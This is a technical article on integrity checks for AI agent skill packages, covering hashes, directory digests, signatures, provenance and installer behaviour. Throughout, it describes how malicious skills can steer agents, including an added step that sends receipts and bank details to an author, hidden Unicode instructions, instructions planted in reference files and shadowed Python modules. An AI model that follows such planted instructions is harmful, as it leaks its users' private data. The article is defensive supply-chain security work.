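# Signing, hash pinning and provenance for agent skill packages

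## What a skill package is and what an integrity check can show

An agent skill, or skill package, is a folder of files that gives an AI agent instructions for one kind of task. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and send network requests. The folder holds a text file named SKILL.md and often scripts, reference documents and templates. After a user installs a skill, the agent loads its text when a task calls for it and follows the instructions with the permissions the user has granted. People share skills, like software libraries, through public code repositories and registries (services or lists where users find and download skills).

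An integrity check tests whether a skill package is what the user takes it to be. Ordinary software distribution has four mechanisms for this: content hashes, which identify the exact bytes; signatures, which tie the bytes to the holder of a key; provenance attestations, which are signed records of how the files came to be; and version pins, which accept only one named release. Each mechanism checks something narrow, which users easily forget when a website shows a green tick.

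### The format

The format is an open standard, also named Agent Skills, and its *Specification* is a few pages long. SKILL.md starts with a short header, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The frontmatter has two required fields, `name` and `description`. The `name` can contain at most 64 lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, and must match the folder name. The `description` covers what the skill does and when to use it, and is limited to 1,024 characters. Four other fields are optional. `license` gives the licence name, `compatibility` lists any environment requirements, `metadata` holds any other keys and values the author wants to add, and `allowed-tools`, which is still experimental, lists pre-approved tools.

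Take an invented skill, `travel-claims`, by an equally invented accountant, Mara Lind. Her SKILL.md reads:

```
---
name: travel-claims
description: Fills in a travel expense claim from receipts.
  Use when the user wants to claim travel costs.
metadata:
  author: Mara Lind
  version: "1.2"
---
1. Read every receipt in the folder that the user names.
2. Look up the daily allowance in references/rates.md.
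3. Run scripts/total.py to add up the amounts.
4. Fill in assets/claim.xlsx and show it to the user.
```

The three subfolders follow the specification's conventions, with `scripts/` for code, `references/` for documents, and `assets/` for templates and data. A skill may also contain any other file.

Agents load a skill package in three stages, a scheme known in Agent Skills as progressive disclosure. At startup, the loader (the part of the agent software that reads installed skills) gives the model only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). When a task matches the description, the model receives the whole body of `SKILL.md`, which should be under 5,000 tokens. Everything else stays on disk until the instructions lead the agent to open or run it. The model therefore receives Mara's description in every session, even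 those unrelated to travel, but may not read `rates.md` for weeks. An attacker can put malicious text in the description, where it always loads, or in a separate file, where someone who only skims `SKILL.md` would miss it.

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), a study of attacks on skill registries, describes SKILL.md as "operational text" because it affects both which skill the agent selects and what the agent then does. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a skill of any kind as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π the policy that turns observations and history into actions, T the condition for stopping, and R the interface through which an agent calls the skill. In `travel-claims`, the description supplies most of C, and π is largely four English sentences. A hash or a signature can cover those sentences, but the agent's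 actions also depend on the model, the receipts and the host (the agent product that runs the skill). Tools and permissions remain specific to the host, as Griffiths (2026) points out in *Build once, run on any agent*, so a skill that is harmless in an agent without network access may be harmful, with no change to its files, in an agent that has it.

### Who maintains the specification, and what it leaves out

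Anthropic developed skills for its coding agent, Claude Code, and launched them in October 2025. It published the format as an open standard that December. On October 22, 2026, it gave the standard's name, logo, code repositories and web domain to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had founded with Block and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals, with David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag as lead maintainers.

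The format is in wide use on any of the available counts. More than 70 agent platforms have integrated it, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Anthropic reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, attributes the million to listings on skills.sh, Vercel's registry. In February, Vercel (2026) had reported 69,000 skills and 2 million installations. If both pairs of figures are right, skills grew about fourteenfold in eight months and installations 140-fold, which raises some doubt about whether the two installation counts measure the same thing. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) cautions that outsiders cannot check the vendor's numbers. GWU OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source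 office, gives a higher count, citing directories with about 1.9 million public skills from GitHub.

As of late October 2026, the specification did not require a digest of the files, a signature or a verified author. An author's name and a version number appear in it only as an example of what someone might put under `metadata`, which accepts any text. The project's validator, `skills-ref validate`, checks that the frontmatter is well formed and follows the naming rules. Google Cloud's skill registry uses the same fields and also treats authors and versions as free metadata. The day after the standard came out, the programmer Simon Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified" (*Agent Skills*, 2025).

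The specification has no version number. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap with versioned releases, a formal process for proposals and security guidance for people who write and install skills, but KIberblick notes that it has no dates. I don't think the lack of signatures is a serious fault in itself, since a file format need not carry them. The tar archive format has none, and Linux distributors built signing around it. But it does mean that each registry, installer and loader has to add its own integrity checks or go without.

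### From the author to the model

Mara writes `travel-claims` on her laptop and uploads it to her GitHub repository. A registry lists it. Some registries store a copy of the files, while others only point to the repository. Tomas, who works at a different firm, finds the listing and runs an installer, which downloads the folder to a directory such as `.agents/skills/` on his disk. When his agent next starts, the loader scans that directory and shows the model the name and description fields Mara wrote. When Tomas asks for help with his receipts from Lisbon, the model receives the skill's four steps. An attacker can act at five points along this path.

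A stranger can impersonate Mara without breaking into anything, by uploading a folder named `travel-claims` from an account named `mara-lind-tools` and typing Mara's name under `metadata`. The specification ties a skill's name only to its folder, so both packages are valid. A stranger's skill can also take precedence over Mara's on Tomas's own disk. Under the Agent Skills guide for loader developers, a skill in the current project overrides one of the same name in the user's home directory. If Tomas opens a stranger's project that contains its own `travel-claims`, the loader uses the stranger's text instead of Mara's. The guide recommends logging a warning and suggests that loaders accept project skills only from folders the user has marked as trusted.

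Someone can alter the files in transit or at the registry without access to Mara's account. An encrypted connection protects the download from people on the network between Tomas and the server, but not from someone who controls the server.

A skill can change after it has been reviewed. Tomas's colleague Ines reads the whole folder on Monday and approves it. On Thursday the installer fetches whatever is on the main branch of the repository, which may include a line that Ines never saw. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for testing agents against attack, lists silent modification through an update as a risk alongside poisoning before publication. A skill can also change after installation. Under the loader guide, a loader may reread the body of SKILL.md at each activation, and it then picks up any edit that another program has made on disk in the meantime.

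When an author is compromised, the attacker has Mara's password, access token or signing key and publishes as her. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) combines signing with machine-checked limits on what a skill can do, but still describes key theft as "the same residual that all signed-artefact ecosystems face".

A malicious author is even harder to guard against. Suppose Mara herself adds a fifth step that has the agent send the receipts and Tomas's bank details to her own address "for validation". She publishes the skill from her own account and signs it with her own key, and no file changes in transit. The threat is realistic, since Jiang and colleagues report nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a single marketplace during the ClawHavoc campaign.

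Since November 24, 2026, Claude can receive skills without the user installing anything. These skills come directly from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol for connecting agents to outside services, and they change whenever the server does. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* notes that Anthropic's announcement does not explain how anyone reviews the instructions in these skills.

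### Hash functions and public-key signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a value of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters; for the three letters `abc` the digest begins `ba7816bf`. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single byte gives an unrelated one. There are more possible inputs than digests, so some inputs must share a digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Finding a second file with the same digest as Mara's would take about 2^256 attempts, and finding any two files that share a digest would take about 2^128, both far more than anyone can make. If Tomas computes the digest of the file he received and it matches a digest from a source he trusts, he therefore has the file that digest was computed from. He needs a trusted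 source for the digest because, if one server supplies both the file and the digest, anyone who can replace the file can replace the digest too.

A public-key signature ties a digest to a key. Mara generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. In a toy example of RSA, one of the older schemes, she picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. From the primes she derives a private exponent, 7. To sign the digest 4, she computes 4^7 mod 33 (the remainder of 16,384 after division by 33), which is 16. To check the signature, Tomas raises 16 to the published exponent, 3, and divides the result, 4,096, by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest of his file, so the signature is valid. A file with the digest 5 would fail. To sign that file, an attacker would need the private exponent, and the known way to find it is to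 factor 33, which is trivial here but infeasible for a product of more than 600 digits. (Real RSA signatures also pad the digest, and newer schemes use different mathematics.) A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these bytes, but Tomas has to learn some other way that the key is Mara's.

### Five questions about one folder

A matching digest shows that two copies contain the same bytes. Ines recorded a digest on Monday, and Tomas's copy matches it on Thursday. He knows that he has exactly what Ines read, and that nobody has tampered with it at the registry or quietly changed it since her review. He can't tell from the match who wrote it, because the digests would also have matched if Ines had reviewed the impostor's folder by mistake.

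To find out who vouches for the package, Tomas checks its signature against a public key that Mara gave him in person. If the signature is valid, someone with her private key approved these bytes. But Mara may not have known everything that was in the folder when she signed it. She may have copied `total.py` from a forum, or malware on her laptop may have edited it an hour earlier.

A provenance attestation records how the files in a skill package were made. For example, it could show that an automated service assembled the folder from a particular commit (a saved state of the repository) and that no file came from Mara's laptop. That record remains true even after Mara finds that version 1.2 uses last year's allowances and replaces it with 1.3.

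Whether a skill's version is still the one to use matters even without an attacker. GWU OSPO describes a skill that prepares research budgets from pay rates and sponsors' rules, and warns that once out of date, it will keep producing confident, well-formatted results based on old rules. But a current version can still be malicious. Suppose Tomas confirms that 1.3 is the latest release and that Mara has not withdrawn it. If 1.3 is the release with the fifth step, he would still be running an attack.

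*Is it safe to follow?* The table covers all five questions for each of the five attacks. It assumes that Tomas has Ines's digest and Mara's genuine public key, and that Ines missed the fifth step when she read the malicious author's folder.

| Attack | Same bytes as Ines read? | Signed with Mara's key? | Made from Mara's repository? | Current version? | Safe to follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
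| Impersonation | No | No | No | Yes, under the impostor's account | No |
| Alteration at the registry | No | No | No | Yes, by its label | No |
| Change after review, in a release that Mara signs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compromised author | No | Yes, if the attacker has the key | Yes, if the attacker has the account | Yes, until someone notices | No |
| Malicious author | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

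A missing signature also does not mean that a skill is unsafe. A skill that Tomas wrote for himself last night has no signature, attestation or version number, and may be safe.

The last column depends on what the text means and what the agent can do with it, so somebody has to read the skill, test it or restrict the agent's permissions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* notes that a signature does help after the fact, because an insider who signs a declaration of the capabilities his harmful skill needs has left unusually good evidence against himself. But the person about to run a skill is often a poor judge of it. GWU OSPO attributes this to the purpose of skills, which is to package expertise for people who have less of it. Tomas installed `travel-claims` because he does not know the allowance rules, so he is unlikely to notice if the ones in `rates.md` are wrong.

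## Content hashes and what they must cover

Ines's digest helps Tomas only if it covers everything the agent may read or run, not just SKILL.md. Step 3 of `travel-claims` runs `scripts/total.py`. If someone at the registry replaces that script with one that also uploads the receipts, SKILL.md and its digest stay the same. The attacker could also use a text file, such as `references/rates.md`, by adding an instruction to email him the receipts first. The agent would read that instruction as part of the skill.

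The Agent Skills specification recommends moving detailed material from SKILL.md into other files, which a hash of SKILL.md alone doesn't cover. *You Can Now Distribute Agent Skills with the `gh` Command*, a walkthrough of GitHub's installer, uses a web-development advice skill with 20 files, so a hash of SKILL.md would miss 19 of them.

Some tools hash only SKILL.md. Semantica's *skills* (2026), the code that installs one vendor's own skills, stores a hash of that file so it can detect a user's edits before overwriting or deleting it. The hash is enough for that purpose, but it would not detect a replaced script.

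### Building a directory digest

A directory digest covers all the files at once, by rules that each tool has to choose for itself. Pico, in *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One*, gives a short set on behalf of AgentLair, a vendor that runs signing services for agents. With one step added for paths, the procedure is:

1. List every file in the folder and its subfolders.
2. Write each path relative to the top of the skill, with forward slashes, so that `C:\Users\Tomas\skills\travel-claims\scripts\total.py` becomes `scripts/total.py`.
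3. Sort the paths by their bytes.
4. Hash the content of each file.
5. Write one line per file, with its path and its hash, and hash the whole list.

With H for SHA-256 and NUL for a byte of value zero, the formula is:

```
line(i) = path(i) + NUL + H(content(i)) + newline
D       = H( line(1) + line(2) + ... + line(n) )
```

Take a cut-down `travel-claims` with only two files. Let s be the hash of SKILL.md and t the hash of the script. The list is:

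```
SKILL.md          NUL  s  newline
scripts/total.py  NUL  t  newline
```

The directory digest D is the hash of those two lines. If an attacker edits the script, its hash t changes, which changes the second line and therefore D. Renaming the script leaves t the same but changes the path on that line, so D still changes. Deleting the script removes the line, which also changes D. To make any of these changes without changing D, the attacker would have to find a different input with the same SHA-256 hash.

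The separators in each line help prevent different folders from producing the same hash input. Suppose a program simply joined each file's name to its content and hashed the result. A folder with one file named `a` that holds `bc` would give the input `abc`, and so would a folder with one file named `ab` that holds `c`. Their digests would be identical without any weakness in SHA-256. With more files, an attacker could even fold a whole second file, name included, into the end of the first. The formula above avoids this because a file name cannot contain a NUL byte, so the path ends at the first one, and the hash after it has a fixed length. For the two small folders, the lists begin with `a`, NUL, H(`bc`) and with `ab`, NUL, H(`c`), which are different inputs.

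Leaving file names out of the hash is also a mistake, even if the program hashes every byte of content. Suppose SKILL.md ends with the line "Never send receipts outside the firm", and the next file in order is `references/rates.md`. Someone could move that line to the start of `references/rates.md` without changing the joined content or its hash, but the agent would no longer see the rule unless it opened that file.

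Everyone who computes the digest must follow the same rules, including how to sort the files and encode their hashes. Byte order puts capital letters before small ones, so `SKILL.md` comes before `assets/claim.xlsx`. A sort that ignores case puts `SKILL.md` last, after `scripts/total.py`. Programs can also write each hash in the list as 32 raw bytes or as 64 hexadecimal characters. Either choice is secure, but if two programs choose differently, an unchanged folder will fail the check. The agreed rules define a canonical form, meaning a single way to turn a given folder into a string of bytes. Signatures over a whole directory, such as NVIDIA's, also need a canonical form.

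### Archive, manifest and git tree

Packing the folder into one archive file before hashing it avoids most of these choices. Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages* describes how the software consultancy publishes its skills this way. Its website has a discovery index, which is a list at a fixed address that installers can read. The index uses a format that Cloudflare drafted, and each entry gives a skill's name, description, type, download address and SHA-256 digest. The digest covers the SKILL.md file if that is the whole skill, or a compressed archive if the skill has several files. Cloudflare's draft requires installers to hash what they download and refuse it if the digest doesn't match. This check comes before unpacking, so the unpacking code never has to handle an altered archive.

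The drawback is that an archive, as Evil Martians points out, also records the files' order, permissions and modification times, and the compression program adds its own timestamp. If Mara packs an unchanged folder on Monday and again on Tuesday, she can get two different digests. She can prevent this by sorting the names, setting the owner and date to fixed values, and turning off the compressor's timestamp. The digest is still of little use to Tomas after installation, because he then has a folder, and to check it he would have to rebuild the archive byte for byte with the same settings and probably the same software.

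A per-file manifest is the list from step 5, which the publisher distributes as well as hashes. Tomas can recompute it from the installed folder at any time and see which files, if any, differ. Ines might then need to reread only one page instead of the whole skill. The directory digest D is the hash of the manifest, so a publisher can offer both without extra work.

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, already provides the third design. It identifies every object by the hash of its type, its length, a NUL byte and its content. Each folder is stored as an object called a tree. According to Git's documentation, a tree lists the name and type of every entry with the identifier of its content. A subfolder's entry holds the identifier of its own tree, so the identifier at the top depends on every file below it, just as D does. It does not depend on modification times, the commit message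 or who made the commit, and Git does not record empty folders. If Mara edits another skill in the same repository, the commit identifier changes but the tree identifier for `travel-claims` does not.

Most git repositories still use SHA-1, an older hash function with 160-bit digests. In February 2017 the SHAttered attack produced a practical SHA-1 collision, two different files with the same digest. Git then adopted a hardened version that is not vulnerable to that attack, though Git's documentation still describes SHA-1 as weak and moving away from it as prudent. To exploit a collision, an attacker has to prepare both files. A collision is therefore little help to a stranger trying to imitate Mara's existing script, but a malicious author could show Ines one file and send Tomas the other.

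In late 2018, Git's developers chose SHA-256 as the successor to SHA-1. Adoption has been slow because hosting services also have to support it. According to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026), GitLab had supported it for a year by September 2026, and GitHub had just announced a private beta, with general availability due a few months later. The developers plan to make the change in Git 3.0 and to release that version in spring 2027.

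| | Archive digest | Per-file manifest | Git tree identifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File names and contents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File permissions | Yes | Only if the format adds them | Only whether a file is executable |
| Modification times | Yes, unless the packer fixes them | No | No |
| Can Tomas recompute it from the installed folder? | Only by rebuilding the exact archive | Yes | Yes, with git |
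| Does it show which file changed? | No | Yes | Yes, if he has both trees |
| Usual hash function | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | SHA-1, with SHA-256 on the way |

The three values for one folder are completely different, even when two of them use SHA-256. A 64-character hash on a web page is therefore little use as a check unless the publisher also states what to hash. I would choose a manifest for skills, because people keep them as loose folders and edit them, and an archive digest for the download itself. A publisher can use both.

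### Hard cases

Windows programs often end lines with a carriage return and a line feed, while Linux and macOS use only a line feed. The parser pattern in *Specification Reference*, a third-party guide to the format, accepts both, so two copies of SKILL.md can load identically but have different digests. Git can convert line endings when it writes files to a Windows disk, and it converts them back before computing an identifier. Git then reports no change, but a manifest computed from the raw bytes does not match.

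It is safer to hash the raw bytes and have the installer leave them unchanged than to convert all line endings before hashing. The digest can't detect any difference that the conversion erases, such as Windows line endings that can make a script fail on Linux. Also, `claim.xlsx` is a binary file, where the two bytes of a Windows line ending may mean something else.

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, poses a similar problem because it can write é as one character or as a plain e followed by a combining accent. In the usual UTF-8 encoding, the first takes two bytes and the second three. The skill's own name cannot contain an é, but a file name such as `references/café.md` can. Some file systems rewrite such names when they store them, which changes the path in the manifest even though nobody touched the file. A digest format can convert all paths to one form before sorting.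 It then has to reject any folder in which two names become identical after the conversion, because otherwise one file could be substituted for the other. File contents are better left unconverted.

A digest covers invisible characters, but a reviewer can approve it without seeing them. Unicode includes zero-width characters and a block of "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary alphabet but are invisible in most editors. An attacker can use tag characters to add a hidden sentence at the end of step 4. Ines sees four ordinary steps and records the digest of the whole file, including the hidden sentence. Tomas's copy matches that digest, and his agent's model may be able to read the sentence. The specification sets no format restrictions on the body of SKILL.md, so the package is valid. A reviewing tool should display such characters or refuse the file before anyone approves a digest.

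Symbolic links, file-system entries that point to another path, come up in normal use. Vercel's installer documentation, *skills*, recommends keeping one copy of each skill and linking to it from every agent's folder. A hashing program that does not follow links will read only the link to the skill's folder and miss the files inside. If it follows every link, a link inside the skill can lead it to Tomas's private documents or into a loop. Git records the path a link points to, not the content stored there, so that content can change while the tree identifier stays the same. A reasonable rule is to follow the outer link, which the installer made, and reject any link inside the package.

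File permissions matter less, but they complicate comparisons. Git distinguishes ordinary files, executable files and symbolic links, and ignores other Unix permissions. Pico's formula omits permissions, so marking `total.py` as executable changes the git tree identifier but not Pico's digest. The difference is harmless for a skill whose instructions run `python scripts/total.py`, since Python only has to read the file. A format that includes permissions causes problems on Windows, which has no equivalent of the executable flag.

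A verifier that checks only the files listed in the manifest can also miss files added after installation. If an attacker adds `references/update.md`, the verifier never opens it, but the agent may well do so, for instance if SKILL.md contains an instruction to read everything in `references/`. To catch such additions, the verifier has to build a new list from the files in the folder and compare it with the manifest.

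Excluding files from the digest creates the same gap. Pico's digest leaves out SKILL.sig, which holds the signature, and every top-level file whose name starts with a dot. The second exclusion keeps stray files such as macOS's `.DS_Store` from changing the digest. But an author could sign a SKILL.md that tells the agent to read `.notes.md`, then change that file without affecting the digest.

When a Python script imports another file, Python may save a compiled copy in a folder named `__pycache__`, so a skill can fail its hash check after one normal run. Excluding that folder from the hash would be worse, because Python runs the compiled copy without reading the source if the timestamp and size stored in the copy match the source file, and an attacker can forge both. It is safer to have Python write its cache outside the skill's folder.

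### A digest inside the file it describes

The frontmatter of SKILL.md cannot hold a digest of the whole file, even though authors like to keep everything in one place. Adding the digest changes the file, so the digest no longer matches, and nobody knows how to find a file that contains its own SHA-256 digest.

The usual solution is to agree on what to hash in place of the digest. Semantica's source files carry the line `sha256:PLACEHOLDER`. At installation, the program fills in its version number, hashes the file with the placeholder in it, and then replaces the placeholder with the hash. To check the file later, it puts the placeholder back, hashes the file again and compares the results. It changes only that line of the frontmatter, so an author can still write about placeholders in the body. For signed commits, Git similarly removes the signature fields and signs what is left.

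The other solution is to put the signed statement in a separate file, such as SKILL.sig, and exclude that file from the digest. Pico's post also allows the statement to go in the frontmatter, but its hashing steps do not remove it first, so following them exactly would create the circular dependency.

A digest stored in the same file as the content it covers catches accidental damage and honest edits, which is all that Semantica uses it for. It does not stop an attacker unless someone signs it, because the attacker can replace both the content and the digest.

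### What gh skill does to SKILL.md

In April 2026 GitHub added the `gh skill` command to its command-line program. When the command installs a skill, it writes the git tree identifier of the source directory into the installed SKILL.md, together with the repository and the tag or commit. The record is inside the file so that it stays with the skill when people or agents copy it to another project. If Tomas copies `travel-claims` to another project, `gh skill update` can still find Mara's repository and compare the recorded identifier with the current one.

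The walkthrough prints the header of a real installed skill. If the command treats Mara's file the same way, Tomas's copy would start like this, with T for the tree identifier:

```
---
description: Fills in a travel expense claim from receipts. Use when the user wants to claim travel costs.
metadata:
  author: Mara Lind
  github-path: skills/travel-claims
  github-ref: (the tag or commit)
  github-repo: (the address of Mara's repository)
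  github-tree-sha: T
  version: "1.2"
name: travel-claims
---
```

A pinned skill has a fifth field, `github-pinned`. In the real example, all the fields are in alphabetical order, with `description` before `name`. This suggests that the command reads the whole header and writes it out again rather than adding lines to it, though the walkthrough does not show the original.

The rest of this case is inferred from the documentation, not tested. Suppose Mara publishes and signs a digest D of her skill's directory. Tomas installs the skill with `gh skill`, which changes SKILL.md, and later runs a verifier on the installed copy. The verifier computes a different digest, D′, so a strict check fails even though nobody has attacked the skill. The result would resemble a test in which Pico added one byte to a signed skill's README. The signature was still valid for the old digest, but the folder no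 longer matched that digest, so the verifier reported that someone had modified the skill after signing. The same message would be accurate in Tomas's case, but his own installer would have made the change.

The tree identifier has the same problem. T describes Mara's folder before installation. If Tomas runs git's hashing over his installed folder, he gets a different value, because T was not in the file when git computed it. T therefore can't directly verify the installed copy, and the update command doesn't seem to use it that way. According to GitHub, the command reads the recorded metadata and looks for changes upstream. If malware edits `total.py` on Tomas's disk, the recorded T still matches the one in Mara's repository, so the command would presumably report nothing to update.

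Two installations of the same skill may have different digests even if nobody has tampered with either. If Ines installs by tag and Tomas by commit, they get the same files from Mara but different text in `github-ref`, and so different digests. When a skill is installed from a local folder, the command copies the files and adds tracking metadata about the local path, according to GitHub's *gh skill install*. Tomas could therefore verify a folder, install it, and have a copy that fails the same check.

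According to GitHub's *gh-skill-publish*, the publishing command removes the added `github-` fields so that a publisher does not pass on someone else's installation record. But removing them does not restore Mara's original bytes if the installer has also reordered the header and joined her two-line description into one line. A verifier could instead parse the header and compare the values, though it would then depend on its parser reading the header exactly as the agent's does.

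Checking the folder before the installer rewrites SKILL.md is more reliable. Tomas's installer could download the folder, check its digest against D, write the tracking fields, and record a second digest for the installed form. If a skill is already installed, he can fetch the original at the recorded commit, check that against D, and compare it with his copy. Every file except SKILL.md should match exactly, and he can read the differences in SKILL.md himself. He should get the repository's address from Mara, however, since anyone who can edit the file can also edit `github-repo`. Keeping the tracking data outside the folder would avoid the whole problem, but the data would no longer travel with a copied skill.

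### Bytes and meaning

A harmless edit changes a file's digest as completely as a malicious one does. The developers of Fuchsia, Google's operating system, have a tool that tidies SKILL.md files by removing spaces at the ends of lines and collapsing repeated blank lines. An agent would almost certainly follow the tidied file in the same way, but its digest bears no resemblance to the old one. Changing "show it to the user" to "send it to the user's bank" also produces an unrelated digest, so a reviewer has to compare the texts to find out which edit was dangerous. A team that reformats its skills every week will see a mismatch every week, and people who see many false alarms tend to approve the next one without reading it.

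A matching hash shows only that the folder hasn't changed since it was hashed, so anything malicious in it at that point still passes. Evil Martians say they will host and hash anything bad that someone pushes to a skill's repository "just as faithfully". GitHub warns that it does not verify the skills its command installs, and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts. Mara's malicious fifth step would pass the hash check in every copy of her skill.

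## Signatures and the identity of the author

Ines's digest is useful to Tomas because he knows her and she has read the skill. Most people who install a skill have no such colleague, so they need a digest from the author, signed to show that it came from them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) calls such a signature an integrity claim, in which identity A attests that an artifact has a certain digest. A program can check the digest and the signature, but Tomas has to specify which identity to accept as A.

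### How NVIDIA signs a skill

NVIDIA has the most developed system for signing skills, though it still describes itself as "publicly experimenting" with it. The skills in its public GitHub catalog teach agents to use NVIDIA software, and each comes with a signature in a file named `skill.oms.sig`.

The file uses the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025 for machine-learning models. Like skills, models consist of many files that belong together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest with an entry for each file and one signature over the whole list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately would be weaker, because users could mix signed files from different releases.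 An attacker could combine this year's `SKILL.md` for `travel-claims` with last year's `rates.md`, and both would have Mara's valid signature although she never released them together.

A signature file has several layers:

```
skill.oms.sig
  verification material    the signer's certificate
  envelope
    statement              path and hash of every file
    signature              covers the statement
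```

The statement follows in-toto, a standard for signed claims about files. The envelope contains both the statement and its signature. The signature is "detached", meaning it has its own file, which the manifest does not list.

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* puts signing near the end of the release process. The author writes the skill with a narrow purpose and explicit permissions. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, then searches the whole folder for risky behavior, and someone fixes each high-risk finding or records why it is acceptable. Next, the team completes a skill card, which states the skill's owner, licence and known risks. Finally, NVIDIA signs the folder and publishes it with the signature.

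If NVIDIA signed before the review, every later fix would invalidate the signature. If someone edited the folder between review and signing, the signature would cover text that no reviewer had seen. Tomas couldn't detect this from the signature, because the manifest contains file hashes but not the review's outcome. A valid signature also doesn't rule out known problems, since reviewers can accept a high-risk finding.

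Suppose Tomas's firm also runs delivery vans, and he wants NVIDIA's skill for cuOpt, its route-planning software. To verify the skill, he needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's root certificate, `nv-agent-root-cert.pem`. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name. The root certificate is his trust root, the one he accepts without anyone else vouching for it. He then runs a program called `model-signing`, which does the following:

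1. It reads the signer's certificate from the signature file and checks that it leads back to the root certificate, directly or through other certificates.
2. It takes the public key from the signer's certificate and checks the signature over the list of files.
3. It hashes the files on Tomas's disk and compares the results with the list.
4. Unless he tells it otherwise, it also fails if the folder contains files that are not on the list.

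The root certificate comes from the same GitHub repository as the skills, according to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. An attacker who took over that repository could alter a skill, sign it with a new key and replace the root certificate to match. The altered skill would pass verification for anyone who downloaded the replacement certificate with it, but fail for anyone who had saved the real certificate earlier. Tomas should therefore download the certificate once, compare it with a copy from another source, and keep it. He can then safely check NVIDIA skills obtained from any source, including a mirror or a colleague's laptop.

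NVIDIA advises users to verify the final installed folder. An installer that rewrites SKILL.md, as `gh skill` does, would make an otherwise unmodified NVIDIA skill fail this check.

The verifier is also young software. Sigstore, the open-source signing project that maintains it, still lists its status as alpha in *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). The first stable version had a serious bug, which Sigstore's *Releases* describes under version 1.0.1. When verification failed, the command-line program also printed that it had passed and returned a success code. An automated installer that checked only that code would have accepted an altered skill.

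### Files that nobody signed

Strict verification fails if the folder contains any unsigned file. With the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, the verifier still detects changes to the listed files but accepts added ones. NVIDIA's documentation recommends strict verification for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow additions. Yet the example commands in NVIDIA's blog post and in the NVIDIA catalog's README, which many users will copy, both include the option without explanation.

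There are harmless reasons to allow added files. Python, for example, leaves compiled copies in `__pycache__`. But an added file can also take control of an unchanged script. Suppose `total.py` starts with `import csv`, which loads a standard Python module for reading tables. Python normally looks for modules in the script's own folder first, so an attacker who can write to the skill's folder adds a file named `scripts/csv.py`. The next time the agent adds up receipts, Python runs the attacker's code. That code can upload the receipts and then load the real module, so that the totals still come out right. With the option on, verification succeeds because all the signed files match their hashes. An attack that uses an added text file is less certain to work, because the agent has to open the file.

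With this option, the skill directory on Tomas's disk may contain files that the signature doesn't cover, even if the signature covers every file in the directory NVIDIA signed, as the company claims in its post.

Strict verification can have gaps too. By default, Sigstore's tool ignores git files, such as `.gitignore` and everything under `.git`. Since version 1.1.0, the signature also records which files the signer chose to leave out, and the verifier can skip the same files automatically. A malicious author could exclude `references/rates.md` when signing and rewrite it later, so Tomas should check the list of exclusions as well as the verification result.

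### A key that Tomas accepts himself

Mara can sign a skill without a root certificate. *Skillsign*, a listing in the ClawHub skill registry, describes a small Python tool that uses an ordinary key pair for Ed25519, a signature scheme with 32-byte public keys. Mara gives Tomas her public key once, and he adds it to his list of trusted authors with the `trust` command. When he later verifies a folder, the tool reports any modified, added or removed files and labels the signer as trusted or untrusted.

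The label refers to a key, which the tool displays as 16 hexadecimal digits. As with a digest, Tomas shouldn't take the key from the same page as the skill. Mara can give him the key in person, or he can use one he already has from her earlier work.

Someone who copies Mara's private key can sign anything as her on his own computer, as long as Tomas keeps her key on his list. The theft leaves no public record, so she will probably find out only when somebody shows her a package she didn't sign. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added revocation and "timestamp-aware verification", which presumably keeps signatures from before a theft valid. But a signature's timestamp is only as reliable as the clock it came from, and if that is the signer's own clock, a thief can set it back.

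### A login in place of a key

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to a login, such as a Google or GitHub account. An OMS signature can use either Sigstore or long-lived keys. NVIDIA uses its own certificates, while IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite language models to check the signature for an IBM email address. The Python agent-skill library haiku.skills also uses Sigstore, as its *Signing and verification* describes.

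When Mara signs `travel-claims` with her Google login, the steps are:

1. Her computer generates a new key pair in memory.
2. She logs in, and Google issues a signed token with her email address.
3. Her computer sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to her address and to Google. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes. Fulcio also enters it in a public log.
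5. Her computer signs the folder's digest and sends the signature and certificate to a second public log, Rekor, which returns a signed timestamp.
6. Her computer discards the private key.

haiku.skills saves the result in a file named `SKILL.sigstore`. To verify it, Tomas needs Sigstore's public keys, which his software obtains through a trust root maintained by five keyholders at different organisations. He also has to specify Mara's email address and the login provider he expects. If he doesn't specify the provider, he might accept a certificate based on one that never checked whether the user owned the address.

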